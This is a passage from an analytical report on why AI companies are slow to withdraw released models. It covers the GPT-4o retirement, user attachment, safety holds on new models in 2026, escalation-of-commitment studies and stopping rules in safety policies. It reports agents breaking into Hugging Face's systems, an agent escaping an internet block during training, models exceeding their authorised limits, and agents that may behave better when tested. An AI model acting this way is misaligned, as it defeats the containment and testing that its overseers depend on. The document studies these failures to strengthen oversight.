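Individual users got fifteen days' notice, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's promise of plenty. Organisations with business, enterprise or education accounts had about nine weeks, until 3 April, to keep using GPT-4o inside their customised chatbots, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers also got more time than ordinary users when OpenAI closed Sora. OpenAI has since given longer notice for some models. It gave 90 days' notice that it would remove o3 from ChatGPT and 30 days' for GPT-4.5, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

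De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect of giving users a choice of versions. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had turned cold and rejected them, and others read that nothing had changed. Half of each group also read that they could return to the old version. The table shows how much each group expected to mourn, out of 100.

| | No way back | Option to return |
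|---|---|---|
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |
| Nothing changes | 8 | 16 |

The option to return to an old version reduced the mourning caused by the cold companion by a little over a quarter. When nothing had changed, the same option made people mourn more, perhaps because they suspected a hidden change. These answers concern an imagined update, but they suggest that offering old versions softens a loss without removing it. In a further experiment with 302 users, even an update that only improved the companion's command of language raised expected mourning slightly, from 14 to 21.

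Taking away the choice of model may also have changed what people demanded. In Lai's sample, 52% of the posts that described the change as forced or imposed made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the others. Only 31 posts described the change this way, so the 52% is a rough estimate. If the pattern is real, a firm that lets users choose when to switch within a fixed period might face less opposition than one that switches everyone at once.

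OpenAI gave in in August, when all its paying customers had just lost GPT-4o, and held firm in February, when only a few, strongly attached people still used it. That fits a business calculation better than attachment among executives. Naito argues that customers' attachment leads firms to keep old models longer than they should. The August reversal supports this, but the February decision shows that the effect can wear off once enough customers have moved to other models.

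### A vocal minority or wide harm

The number of protest posts is a poor measure of how many people a withdrawal hurts. The 61,846 posts in Wu's study came from 6,270 accounts, about ten posts each, and the 1,482 in Lai's came from 381. But even a small percentage of users can be a large number of people. If ChatGPT still had the 500 million weekly users it had in spring 2025, 0.1% of them would be half a million people, far more than had posted or signed the petition.

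The firm also needs to know how badly each person is affected. Half a million people who find the new model slightly irritating are a smaller problem than 5,000 who lose their main source of support. A random survey of users would include those who never post. A better test would be to withdraw the model from a randomly chosen half of users in March and from the rest in May, then compare cancellations, requests for help and signs of crisis between the two groups in April. If 3% of the first group and 2% of the second had cancelled, the firm would have lost about 1% of the first group because of the withdrawal, regardless of how many people had threatened online to leave.

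People harmed by the capability are missing from the protest. Some Replika users had complained that their companions made unwanted sexual advances. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) quotes a user whose companion kept sexualising the conversation after the user said they were a minor. People who quit the app for such reasons had little reason to join a forum and welcome the change. A firm that counted only reactions to the removal would have missed them, so it should consider complaints about the feature alongside complaints about its removal.

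### When attachment is the reason to withdraw

Distress at a withdrawal can mean that the product was helping people or that they had become dependent on it. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* treats grief as an expected response to losing support but also describes compulsive use that resembles addiction. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises research on Replika which found that some users felt their companion had needs they had to meet. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that it is a safety problem in itself if a model's warmth leads people to oppose its removal.

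Customers can become devoted to both helpful and harmful products, so a firm cannot tell from the strength of a protest whether a capability is good for its users. It would have to look at how they live. If they sleep less, see fewer people and have tried to stop, their attachment is a reason to withdraw the capability. If they are coping better and still see their friends, their attachment is a reason to keep the capability or to build a replacement that does the same job. The answer may differ between users of one product, and for children the firm should need less evidence of harm before it acts.

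Even when attachment is harmful, a sudden removal may hurt the most dependent people first. A firm could close the feature to new users at once, so that no more people become attached, then reduce it gradually for existing users and direct them to help. When Replika restored its feature, it excluded new users, but its purpose was to satisfy existing customers, and it set no end date. A gradual exit would not suit a feature that gives sexual content to minors or dangerous advice to someone in crisis, since each extra week would expose more people to it.

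In October 2026, a supporter of the #keep4o campaign proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights once it stopped developing the model, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Users could then keep GPT-4o without OpenAI having to run it. But if the lawsuits' claims about the model are true, OpenAI would lose the ability to correct it while the people most attached to it kept using it.

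## Holding back unreleased models and withdrawing released ones

Customers can't protest at losing a model they have never used. If the psychological explanation is right, executives probably also find such a model easier to give up. In the worked example on loss aversion, they refused to launch a feature that they would have kept if they had already counted its revenue as theirs. If release changes decisions in this way, firms are likely to delay new models more readily than they withdraw equally dangerous ones already on sale.

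In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all held back new models for safety reasons while continuing to sell existing ones. This fits the prediction, but the new models differed from the existing ones in other ways besides not yet having customers.

### What the firms held back

OpenAI's first pause followed a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face's systems. In August, OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for a little over two weeks and then released it to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

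OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got around a block on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, so the wording could cover customers' use, but the press treated the measure as a pause in training.

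On 28 September OpenAI decided not to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, and that it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

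Two days later, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being and gave access only to a restricted group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Argon was still being evaluated when Anthropic filed its prospectus in late October, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

In the summer of 2022, when Anthropic had about 50 people and no customers, it finished training the first Claude and decided to keep testing it instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". In 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February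 to June. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that this delay had probably used up much of a several-month lead.

On 30 November Amodei announced three further measures in an essay. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

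The third measure is an experimental 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers may use the model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. The wait gives people time to study a new model before researchers use it to build the next one. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Nolan adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

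### What stayed on sale

In these episodes, none of the three companies appears to have announced that customers would lose an existing product, and press reports mention no such loss. In 2026 Anthropic did suspend Fable 5, a model already on sale, but on an order from outside the company. The firms also kept launching products, as the table shows. The dates for GPT-6 Sol and the later Gemini models come from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account.

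| Firm | What it held back | What it launched in the same months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training in August and September, and GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra in September, to a limited set of users at first, and GPT-6 Sol on 22 September |
| Google | General release of Gemini 4 Argon from 30 September | Four Gemini 4 models from mid-October, the last of them Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, then Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |

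Anthropic's launches came after Amodei's call on 12 September for the whole industry to slow down, but they did not break the company's hold on releases, which it announced three weeks after the last launch. A week after Amodei's call, three sources said Anthropic was considering a new model to counter the success of GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Dianne Penn, who manages products for Anthropic's research, defended the company's launches by saying, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

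The announcements gave no evidence that the existing products were dangerous enough to withdraw, so keeping them on sale was not in itself resistance to withdrawal. Withdrawing them would also have done little about some of the dangers. For example, taking Opus 5.5 away from customers would not have protected the weights of Anthropic's next model.

### Amodei's case for slowing down without stopping

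In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to help build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He wrote that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. In November he added that six weeks was "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay.

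Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons, as quoted by the television station WPXI, are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or would notice if it could not. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. Amodei's answer would show whether he objects to stopping unilaterally or opposes a pause mostly for reasons other than the argument about authoritarian states.

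Only one of Amodei's reasons, the benefits of AI, applies directly to products already on sale. It is a stronger argument for keeping a product in use than for training a new one, because people already enjoy the product's benefits. Removing one feature for a month would not let a foreign government overtake Anthropic in research, although a long loss of revenue could slow that research. An executive who accepted Amodei's reasoning could therefore delay a new model and keep an old one without being inconsistent.

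In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that the company also said new models drive customers' usage, and therefore its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. On thezvi's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use AI to improve AI, a process that the 14-day wait slows down.

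The prospectus also lists the dangers of going too fast. Models might develop too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company might discover some of their abilities only after release, once they had caused a serious incident. But companies routinely list everything that could go wrong before they sell shares, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. These passages show that Anthropic recognised the risks of both delay and haste, but not how it weighed them.

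### Delays that outsiders cannot check

Customers know at once when a firm withdraws a product, but they have no similar way to confirm that it has delayed training. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough to go ahead. An engineering problem could have caused the same six-week delay, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened.

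Tech Trenches nevertheless believes that Anthropic did delay something, because the company had told investors about it and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new frontier model, to strengthen protection against weight theft. This appears to be the delay that Amodei presented in November as an example of responsible pacing.

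The 14-day wait is harder to verify. Anthropic draws the line between research on capabilities, which the wait forbids, and research on safety, which it allows. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge which kind of research a project is. But according to Tech Trenches, he does not say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of how staff used the model. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

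Evaluators inside the company could confirm some of these claims. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators the same kind of access as employees. In thezvi's view, the companies have fallen short of that promise, partly because they have intellectual property to hide. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October and reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. A firm could improve on this simply by telling its evaluators the planned training date and the conditions for starting it well in advance, so that they could later report whether the date had moved and why.

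Because of this difference in visibility, the public record may overstate how readily firms hold models back. A firm can describe an ordinary setback as caution, but it can't claim to have withdrawn a product that customers are still using. Firms presumably also delay some models out of caution without announcing it, and outsiders can't tell whether this is more common than setbacks described as caution.

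### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57 (15.9%) on the day it announced the delay, closing at $106.45. This might reassure executives who worry that shareholders will object to a pause, but several other things could have moved the price that day.

Anthropic joined an important group of stock indexes run by MSCI at the close of trading on 30 November. Funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains. According to Nolan, the shares were up about 7% when the market opened, so more than half of the day's rise came later. That would fit funds buying towards the close. However, MSCI had announced the change in advance, so other investors could have bought early to sell to the funds. Shares can also fall when they join an index, as SpaceX's did by nearly 7% on the day they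 joined the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

The essay also contained news unrelated to safety. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, built more quickly with Claude's help. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after this passage attracted attention. Investors who sold those shares might have bought Anthropic's, expecting it to take the software companies' business.

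The pretraining delay was also not entirely new, since careful investors could have read about it in October. Anthropic's share price was swinging widely anyway. It fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $121.04 on 3 December, up 8.3% that day, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026).

The share price therefore cannot be used to estimate what investors thought of the delay. It also does not show how they would react to a withdrawal, because Anthropic had taken nothing away from its paying customers. Researchers could estimate the effect of the essay by comparing the change in Anthropic's share price that day with the changes for other AI companies and for other shares joining the same indexes. The result would still be very uncertain, because there is only one announcement to study.

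### Why unreleased models may be easier to hold back

A firm that weighs costs rationally could behave the same way as one whose executives are loss averse. Delaying an unreleased model doesn't break customers' products or interrupt current sales. If a new model would add 10% to Anthropic's revenue of roughly $1.3 billion a week, delaying it for six weeks would cost about $0.8 billion in revenue. If an existing model brought in half of the company's revenue, withdrawing it for six weeks would cost about $3.9 billion, unless customers moved to another of its models. These percentages are invented, but the difference in cost could easily be large enough to explain the difference in behaviour without any bias.

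The calculation leaves out the value of a lead over competitors. If a rival releases a better model during the delay, customers may leave and the losses may last much longer than six weeks. A firm that believed this might find it cheaper to suspend a minor product than to delay its next frontier model. If it still chose the delay, a simple comparison of costs would not explain its choice.

Unreleased models may also be more dangerous. Freedom Bunker relays claims by people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI that both companies have unreleased models that are far more capable than anything on sale and too dangerous to release. Argon was Google's most powerful model when the company restricted it. If new models can do more harm, even an unbiased executive would restrict them first. But capability alone did not determine what Anthropic released. In April it withheld Mythos Preview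 because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and in June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Safeguards, competition or both may explain the different decisions.

Holding back a release also leaves some dangers in place. Elon Musk suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public even though research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A firm that did so would keep using its most powerful models internally. Customers could not misuse those models, but thieves could still steal them, and the models could still behave in ways their developers did not intend.

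Several of the incidents of 2026 occurred in training or testing, which is another possible reason for treating unreleased models differently. However, the incidents do not divide neatly between released and unreleased models. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anadolu Agency had named Claude Opus 4.7 as one of the models in Anthropic's July disclosure of such breaches, and customers were already using Opus 4.7 by May.

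Anthropic responded by suspending some pre-release tests and pausing its riskier training environments. The response may have been proportionate. Anthropic said that an error during tests with an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, and customers were not using the models there. To show that Anthropic had resisted withdrawal, a critic would need evidence that Opus 4.7 was likely to behave the same way for customers.

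Omission bias could produce the same pattern even if no money were at stake, because doing nothing keeps an unreleased model inside the company and a released one on sale.

The psychological explanation could also apply to unreleased models. A model's revenue may enter a company's forecast well before its release, and executives who judge outcomes against that forecast would see a delay as a loss. OpenAI had reportedly planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks and may already have been counting on sales, but it held the model back. This is mild evidence that forecast revenue isn't enough to make executives resist a delay, although they may simply have found the test results alarming. Holding back the new model also didn't lose OpenAI any sales of the earlier Astra.

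### Isolating the effect of release

A fair comparison would hold the model and the evidence constant. Researchers could compare serious faults that firms discovered in the two weeks before a launch with those discovered in the two weeks after it. Over such a short period, a model's capability hardly changes and few customers come to depend on it. If firms delayed the launch in half of the cases found beforehand and withdrew the model in a fifth of those found afterwards, researchers would need about 40 faults on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

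They would have to use faults found by the same internal tests, because customers tend to find different faults from testers and may publish them. They would also have to exclude cases where the firm could return customers to an earlier version. Such a rollback can be almost painless, as with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, so including those cases would make withdrawal look easier than it usually is.

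Staged releases allow an even closer comparison. Suppose a firm has given a model to 1,000 companies and plans to add 9,000 more next month, but a new test reveals a serious fault. If the firm cancels the expansion but lets the first 1,000 continue, neither the model's capability nor its past incidents can explain the difference, since both groups would be using the same model. The firm may be protecting customers who depend on the model, or its executives may be reluctant to give up existing revenue or to take something away.

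Customers who joined the day before the test would help to separate these causes, because they have not yet built anything on the model. If the firm cut them off as readily as it turned away the companies still waiting, it would likely have spared established customers because they depended on the model. If it let the newcomers stay, the release itself would seem to matter. But the firm might also let them stay to avoid embarrassment, so researchers would need to know what reasons its executives gave at the time.

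A study could let some customers' access expire unless an executive renewed it, as in the earlier test for omission bias. This would help to distinguish the effect of revenue from reluctance to act. Researchers could also check whether executives resist cancelling an expansion more strongly when the forecast already includes its revenue. Google and Anthropic gave Argon and Mythos 5.2 to selected users first, so they may already have records of how they decided whom to add and whom to cut off.

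## Rules and roles inside the firm that make withdrawal easier

Different causes of resistance suggest different remedies, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. If executives keep a product because they approved its launch, the firm can ask someone else to decide. But a new manager takes over the same contracts and computing bills, so appointing one will not change a sound business case for keeping the product. If executives keep it because someone has to order its withdrawal, the firm can let permission to sell it lapse unless someone renews it.

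| Device | Cause it addresses | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to sell lapses unless an executive renews it | Omission bias | None for AI products |
| Sales targets leave out revenue from a feature under investigation | Reference points and rising targets | None for AI products |
| Contracts allow emergency interruptions, and customers have a fallback | The cost of withdrawal to the firm | None for AI products |
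| The product team's budget pays for expected harm to outsiders | Calculation that ignores outsiders | None for AI products |
| The firm sets a stopping rule before launch | Escalation of commitment | Experiments |
| A new person decides whether to continue | Escalation of commitment | Experiments and studies of real companies |
| One named person can switch the feature off, and staff practise doing so | Divided authority and missing routines | None for AI products |
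| The board reads the engineers' original findings | Warnings that weaken as they move up | None for AI products |

### Experiments on giving up a failing product

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared six ways of making people more willing to abandon a losing investment. According to the summary in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, by Pala, Vriens and Vennix, people invested less if they had written down minimum targets below which they would change course. They also invested less if the experimenters made failure less threatening or told them that others would assess how well they had made the decision. Listing the pros and cons of each option did not help. Telling people that others would assess the results of their first investment made them commit more.

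The study's results on accountability have not held up, which weakens the case for an AI company to assess a product manager on how carefully she investigates a fault, whatever happens to the product. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat those results and records it as a failure. The attempt included two experiments, one that followed the original as closely as possible and one that used a stronger version. The entry lists no attempt to repeat the results on minimum targets or threat.

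Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested stopping rules on senior managers, using a business case about a new product that turned out badly. Depending on the condition, between 45% and 100% of the managers kept the product, compared with 14 of 41 in the control group. When the researchers gave the later financial figures to 20 academic experts, all 20 dropped it.

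Two of the five remedies tested in *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) gave managers better information, about either the uncertainty of the forecasts or what the money could earn elsewhere. Neither helped much. Nor did asking managers to write their own stopping rule at launch, and some ignored the rule they had written. A rule set by someone else worked better, and bringing in a new decision-maker worked slightly better still. Even with these two remedies, managers were more reluctant to stop than the control group.

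A company could have its safety staff or board set the conditions for withdrawing a feature before the product team launches it. However, the evidence for this comes from only one imaginary product, and the managers studied risked neither money nor their jobs.

### Who counts as a new decision-maker

Someone who did not approve a launch may still believe in the product. Biyalogorsky and colleagues gave 142 business students and middle managers a case about an improved valve for trucks. Some participants decided whether to launch it and acted as its brand manager. The others gave their views anonymously while an imaginary boss decided. Two years into the case, an uncorrectable production problem had reduced the valve's market share, and the company would have earned more by selling the equipment. Of the 130 participants whose answers the researchers kept, 68 chose to continue anyway.

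Participants who had started out optimistic judged the same bad figures more favourably. They had read that market share accounted for 70% of the valve's prospects, but people tended to give a factor less weight once the results for it were disappointing. A manager at an AI company might likewise call a safety test decisive before launch, then call it minor after the product fails it.

The researchers concluded that this optimism, not responsibility for the launch, was the main cause of escalation, but their figures only partly support this. Responsibility for the launch multiplied the odds of continuing by about 2.3. After they allowed for participants' later beliefs, the estimate was still about 2.2, but it was no longer statistically significant, with a plausible range of about 0.8 to 6. The study shows that people can escalate without having made the first decision, but it was too small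 to rule out an effect of having made it.

If optimism is enough to cause escalation, a colleague who attended the same launch presentations is a poor choice to take over the decision. Loyalty can also cause escalation. *Vicarious Entrapment* gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who inherited John Kennedy's commitment of 16,000 American troops to Vietnam and had raised it to 537,000 near the end of his presidency.

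Sometimes the original decision-maker, who knows the product better than a newcomer does, may be the better person to decide whether to withdraw it. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented the first decision as a real option, a first step that leaves the firm free to stop or continue as it learns more. People shown the project this way treated later bad news as worse and more important, and were less likely to continue. An executive who approves an AI feature for six months, subject to a particular test result, may therefore be more willing to withdraw it than one who approves it without conditions.

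Simple analytical aids might help too. Pala and colleagues asked students to invest up to €1 million in a supermarket strategy, then told them it was failing. In the second round, students with no aid invested about €624,000, those given a list of factors to watch invested €489,000, and those given a diagram of how the factors affected one another invested €433,000. Only the diagram made a statistically clear difference compared with no aid, and its results did not differ reliably from the list's. Each group had only 31 to 47 students, so this is weak evidence against the finding that better information doesn't help.

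### What happens after executives leave

A bank that expects a borrower to default has to set aside money, called a provision, to cover the loss, and eventually write the loan off. Both steps involve admitting that the loan was a mistake. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. Turnover among senior managers predicted higher provisions and more write-offs, but neither of these predicted turnover.

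The order of events makes it less likely that bad loans drove the managers out. But a third factor, such as a worried board or a regulator, could have caused both the departures and the write-offs. New managers also have a selfish reason to admit losses early, because they can blame their predecessors and show better results later.

Weisbach (1995), in *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions*, found that companies were more likely to sell a poor acquisition around the time they changed their chief executive. He counted an acquisition as poor if the company sold it at a loss or the press considered it unprofitable. Boards may sometimes hire a new chief executive because they already want to sell, in which case the change of leader did not cause the sale.

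Mandatory retirements avoid this problem, since a chief executive who leaves at a fixed age does not leave because of bad loans. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* used such departures in India. Incoming chief executives raised provisions and reduced lending, which is better evidence that changing the leader changed the bank's decisions. The banks' share prices then fell. Investors may have learned that the loans were worse than they had thought, or they may have believed that the new leaders were too cautious.

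Such natural experiments can be small. *Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending* (2025) applies the same method to the years around the global financial crisis, when 11 of India's 27 government-controlled banks replaced retiring chief executives.

An AI company can let someone from another division decide whether to pause or withdraw a dangerous feature, which is faster and much less disruptive than replacing the chief executive. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite research on commercial lending in which a change of decision-maker reduced escalation without ending it. A company that does this should track how many sound products the new decision-makers withdraw, because they can be too eager to find fault.

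### Promises to stop in safety policies

Several AI developers have already written some form of stopping rule. In December 2025, METR compared twelve frontier safety policies and found conditions for halting deployment plans in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Six companies had both. The counts in METR's March edition were eight and seven. Between the two editions, xAI added a condition for halting deployment plans and NVIDIA added one for halting development.

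These conditions mostly follow the same pattern. Before releasing a model, a company tests it for a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. If the model has the ability and the company lacks adequate safeguards, the company does not release it. Whether a policy also requires the company to withdraw a model it has already released depends on the policy's wording.

| Developer | What it commits to if safeguards are inadequate | Does the wording cover a model already on sale? |
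|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, if temporary measures are not enough | Yes |
| xAI | It may temporarily shut down a system that makes a catastrophe more likely | Yes, but xAI keeps the choice |
| Microsoft | Pause development and deployment | Probably |
| G42 | Restrict deployment | Probably |
| OpenAI | Do not deploy a model at its "High" capability level until it has reduced the risks | Not clearly |
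| Google DeepMind | Release a model generally only after a governance body accepts the safety case | Not clearly |
| Meta | Stop development at the "critical" risk level | Not clearly |
| Amazon | Do not deploy the model until it has safeguards | Not clearly |
| Naver | Hold the system back until it has reduced the risks | Not clearly |

Companies in the last five rows could still withdraw a product, as OpenAI and Google have done. But if they left one on sale, a critic could not easily show that they had broken their own policies.

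A stopping rule also depends on continued testing, because a company that tests a model thoroughly only before release will rarely find the evidence that would trigger a withdrawal. Nine of the twelve policies specify when or how often the company will evaluate its models, and METR says such tests typically take place before, during and after deployment.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind what those models required. Its promise about existing products was weaker. If it discovered that it had underestimated a model already on sale, it would stop adding customers and check whether existing uses were dangerous. It expected to rarely have to withdraw the model from existing customers.

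The second version, from October 2024, was more specific about products in use. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place at once, it could take temporary measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If these were not enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one until it could meet the standard. This is close to a full stopping rule, with a trigger, a fallback and a condition for return, although Anthropic itself judged whether the temporary measures were enough.

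Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy centres on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's plans for improving safety, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

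Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument about a race to build new models. Keeping a promise has no merit if it makes things worse, and Anthropic changed its policy openly.

Critics replied that a promise to pause matters only when a company has something to lose by pausing, and that Anthropic had dropped its promise as competition put it in that position. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME he was concerned that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. The new condition also means that a rival level with Anthropic can no longer expect it to stop first, so each may keep waiting for the other.

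The dispute over the pledge concerned development, and the argument about a race gives much less support to keeping a faulty product on sale.

### A sample stopping rule

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that works on customers' computers and sometimes takes actions the customer has forbidden. The company will tolerate this in 0.2% of tasks in tests designed to provoke such actions, and considers 1% unacceptable. Before launch, its board could adopt the following rule.

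| Part | Sample wording | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Every Monday, testers give the agent 1,000 tempting tasks. If it takes a forbidden action in six or more, they run another 1,000 within a day. Six or more again trigger the rule. | The agent behaves better in tests than with customers, staff choose easier tasks, or the real fault is one that the tests do not cover. |
| Decider | The head of security, or her named deputy, stops the agent from acting without the customer's approval. She needs nobody's consent. | The chief executive controls her pay and asks her to wait. |
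| Deadline | She acts within 24 hours of the second result. If she does not, access ends automatically. | The product team disputes the result to delay the deadline, or exempts so many customers that little changes. |
| Return | The repaired agent takes a forbidden action in no more than eight of 3,000 new tasks written by outsiders. An executive who did not approve the launch signs the decision. | Engineers repeat the test until the agent passes by luck. |

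The second test run is meant to prevent false alarms. An agent with an acceptable rate of 0.2% has about a 1.7% chance of failing a single run, which over a year of weekly tests amounts to a 58% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring two failures in a row reduces this to about 1.4%. However, an agent with an unacceptable rate of 1% would then go undetected about one week in eight, although rarely two weeks in a row.

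The test for return has similar weaknesses. An agent that still took forbidden actions in 0.5% of tasks would have a 4% chance of passing on a single attempt, but about a 17% chance of passing at least once in five. The company should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the standard stricter each time.

Pala and colleagues raise the more general objection that fixing the stopping condition in advance discourages people from working out what has gone wrong. A hospital might be using the agent to keep a vital system running, or the forbidden actions might all come from one outside tool that the company could block in an hour. Waiting can be valuable, as Dixit explains in his work on hysteresis, and a rigid rule prevents it. The board could allow the chief executive to override the rule once, for no more than three days, if he sends the board his reasons in writing the same day. This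 would keep some flexibility and give the board a record of how he used it.

### Rules that the firm can rewrite

All twelve policies in METR's comparison include a procedure for updating them, while conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development each appear in fewer. Companies have good reasons to revise rules they wrote before they understood the danger, but they can also revise a rule because they are about to break it.

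OpenAI's framework shows how much a revision can change. The version METR quoted in March 2025 allowed OpenAI to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. The version METR quoted in December allowed it to deploy a model with "High" capability once it had sufficiently minimised the risks. The two rules may often lead to the same decision, since OpenAI also assigned the scores, but a score gives outsiders something more definite to check. OpenAI had also removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked, so the framework would no longer require it to act if one of its products became dangerously persuasive.

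A rule that the firm can rewrite still has some force if rewriting it takes time and attracts attention. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must change its published safety framework before it can lawfully depart from it. A board could go further by delaying any weakening of a stopping rule for 90 days and requiring the company to apply the old version to every open incident. The product team could then change the rule only for future faults.

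To show that such rules work, a company would need a record of what happened when they were triggered. For each rule, it would publish the test results, the date of the trigger, who decided, when access ended, what the withdrawal cost and every change to the wording. Rules that have never been triggered provide no such evidence, and a short record provides little, even if it is perfect. A company that obeyed its rules 37% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of obeying them the first three times they were triggered. If a company obeyed its rules all ten times they were triggered, outsiders could be fairly confident that it obeyed them at least 74% of the time, provided that it had reported every trigger.

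A company can follow its stopping rules and still make poor decisions if the rules are badly designed. To test its rules, a company with many features could apply preset stopping rules to a random half of them and leave the rest to ordinary review. After a year, independent experts could compare how long harmful features stayed on sale in each half and how many sound ones the company withdrew by mistake.

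## Withdrawal ordered from outside

A firm that writes its own stopping rule can change that rule and decide for itself when it applies. When a government orders a withdrawal, the firm loses control of both decisions. The executives who approved the launch no longer have the final say, and nobody inside the firm has to take the blame for switching the product off. But officials may understand a product less well than its makers do, and they have biases too. For example, they may be too quick to order a withdrawal, because they could face a public inquiry if they leave a dangerous model on sale, while removing a harmless one mostly inconveniences other people.

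### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

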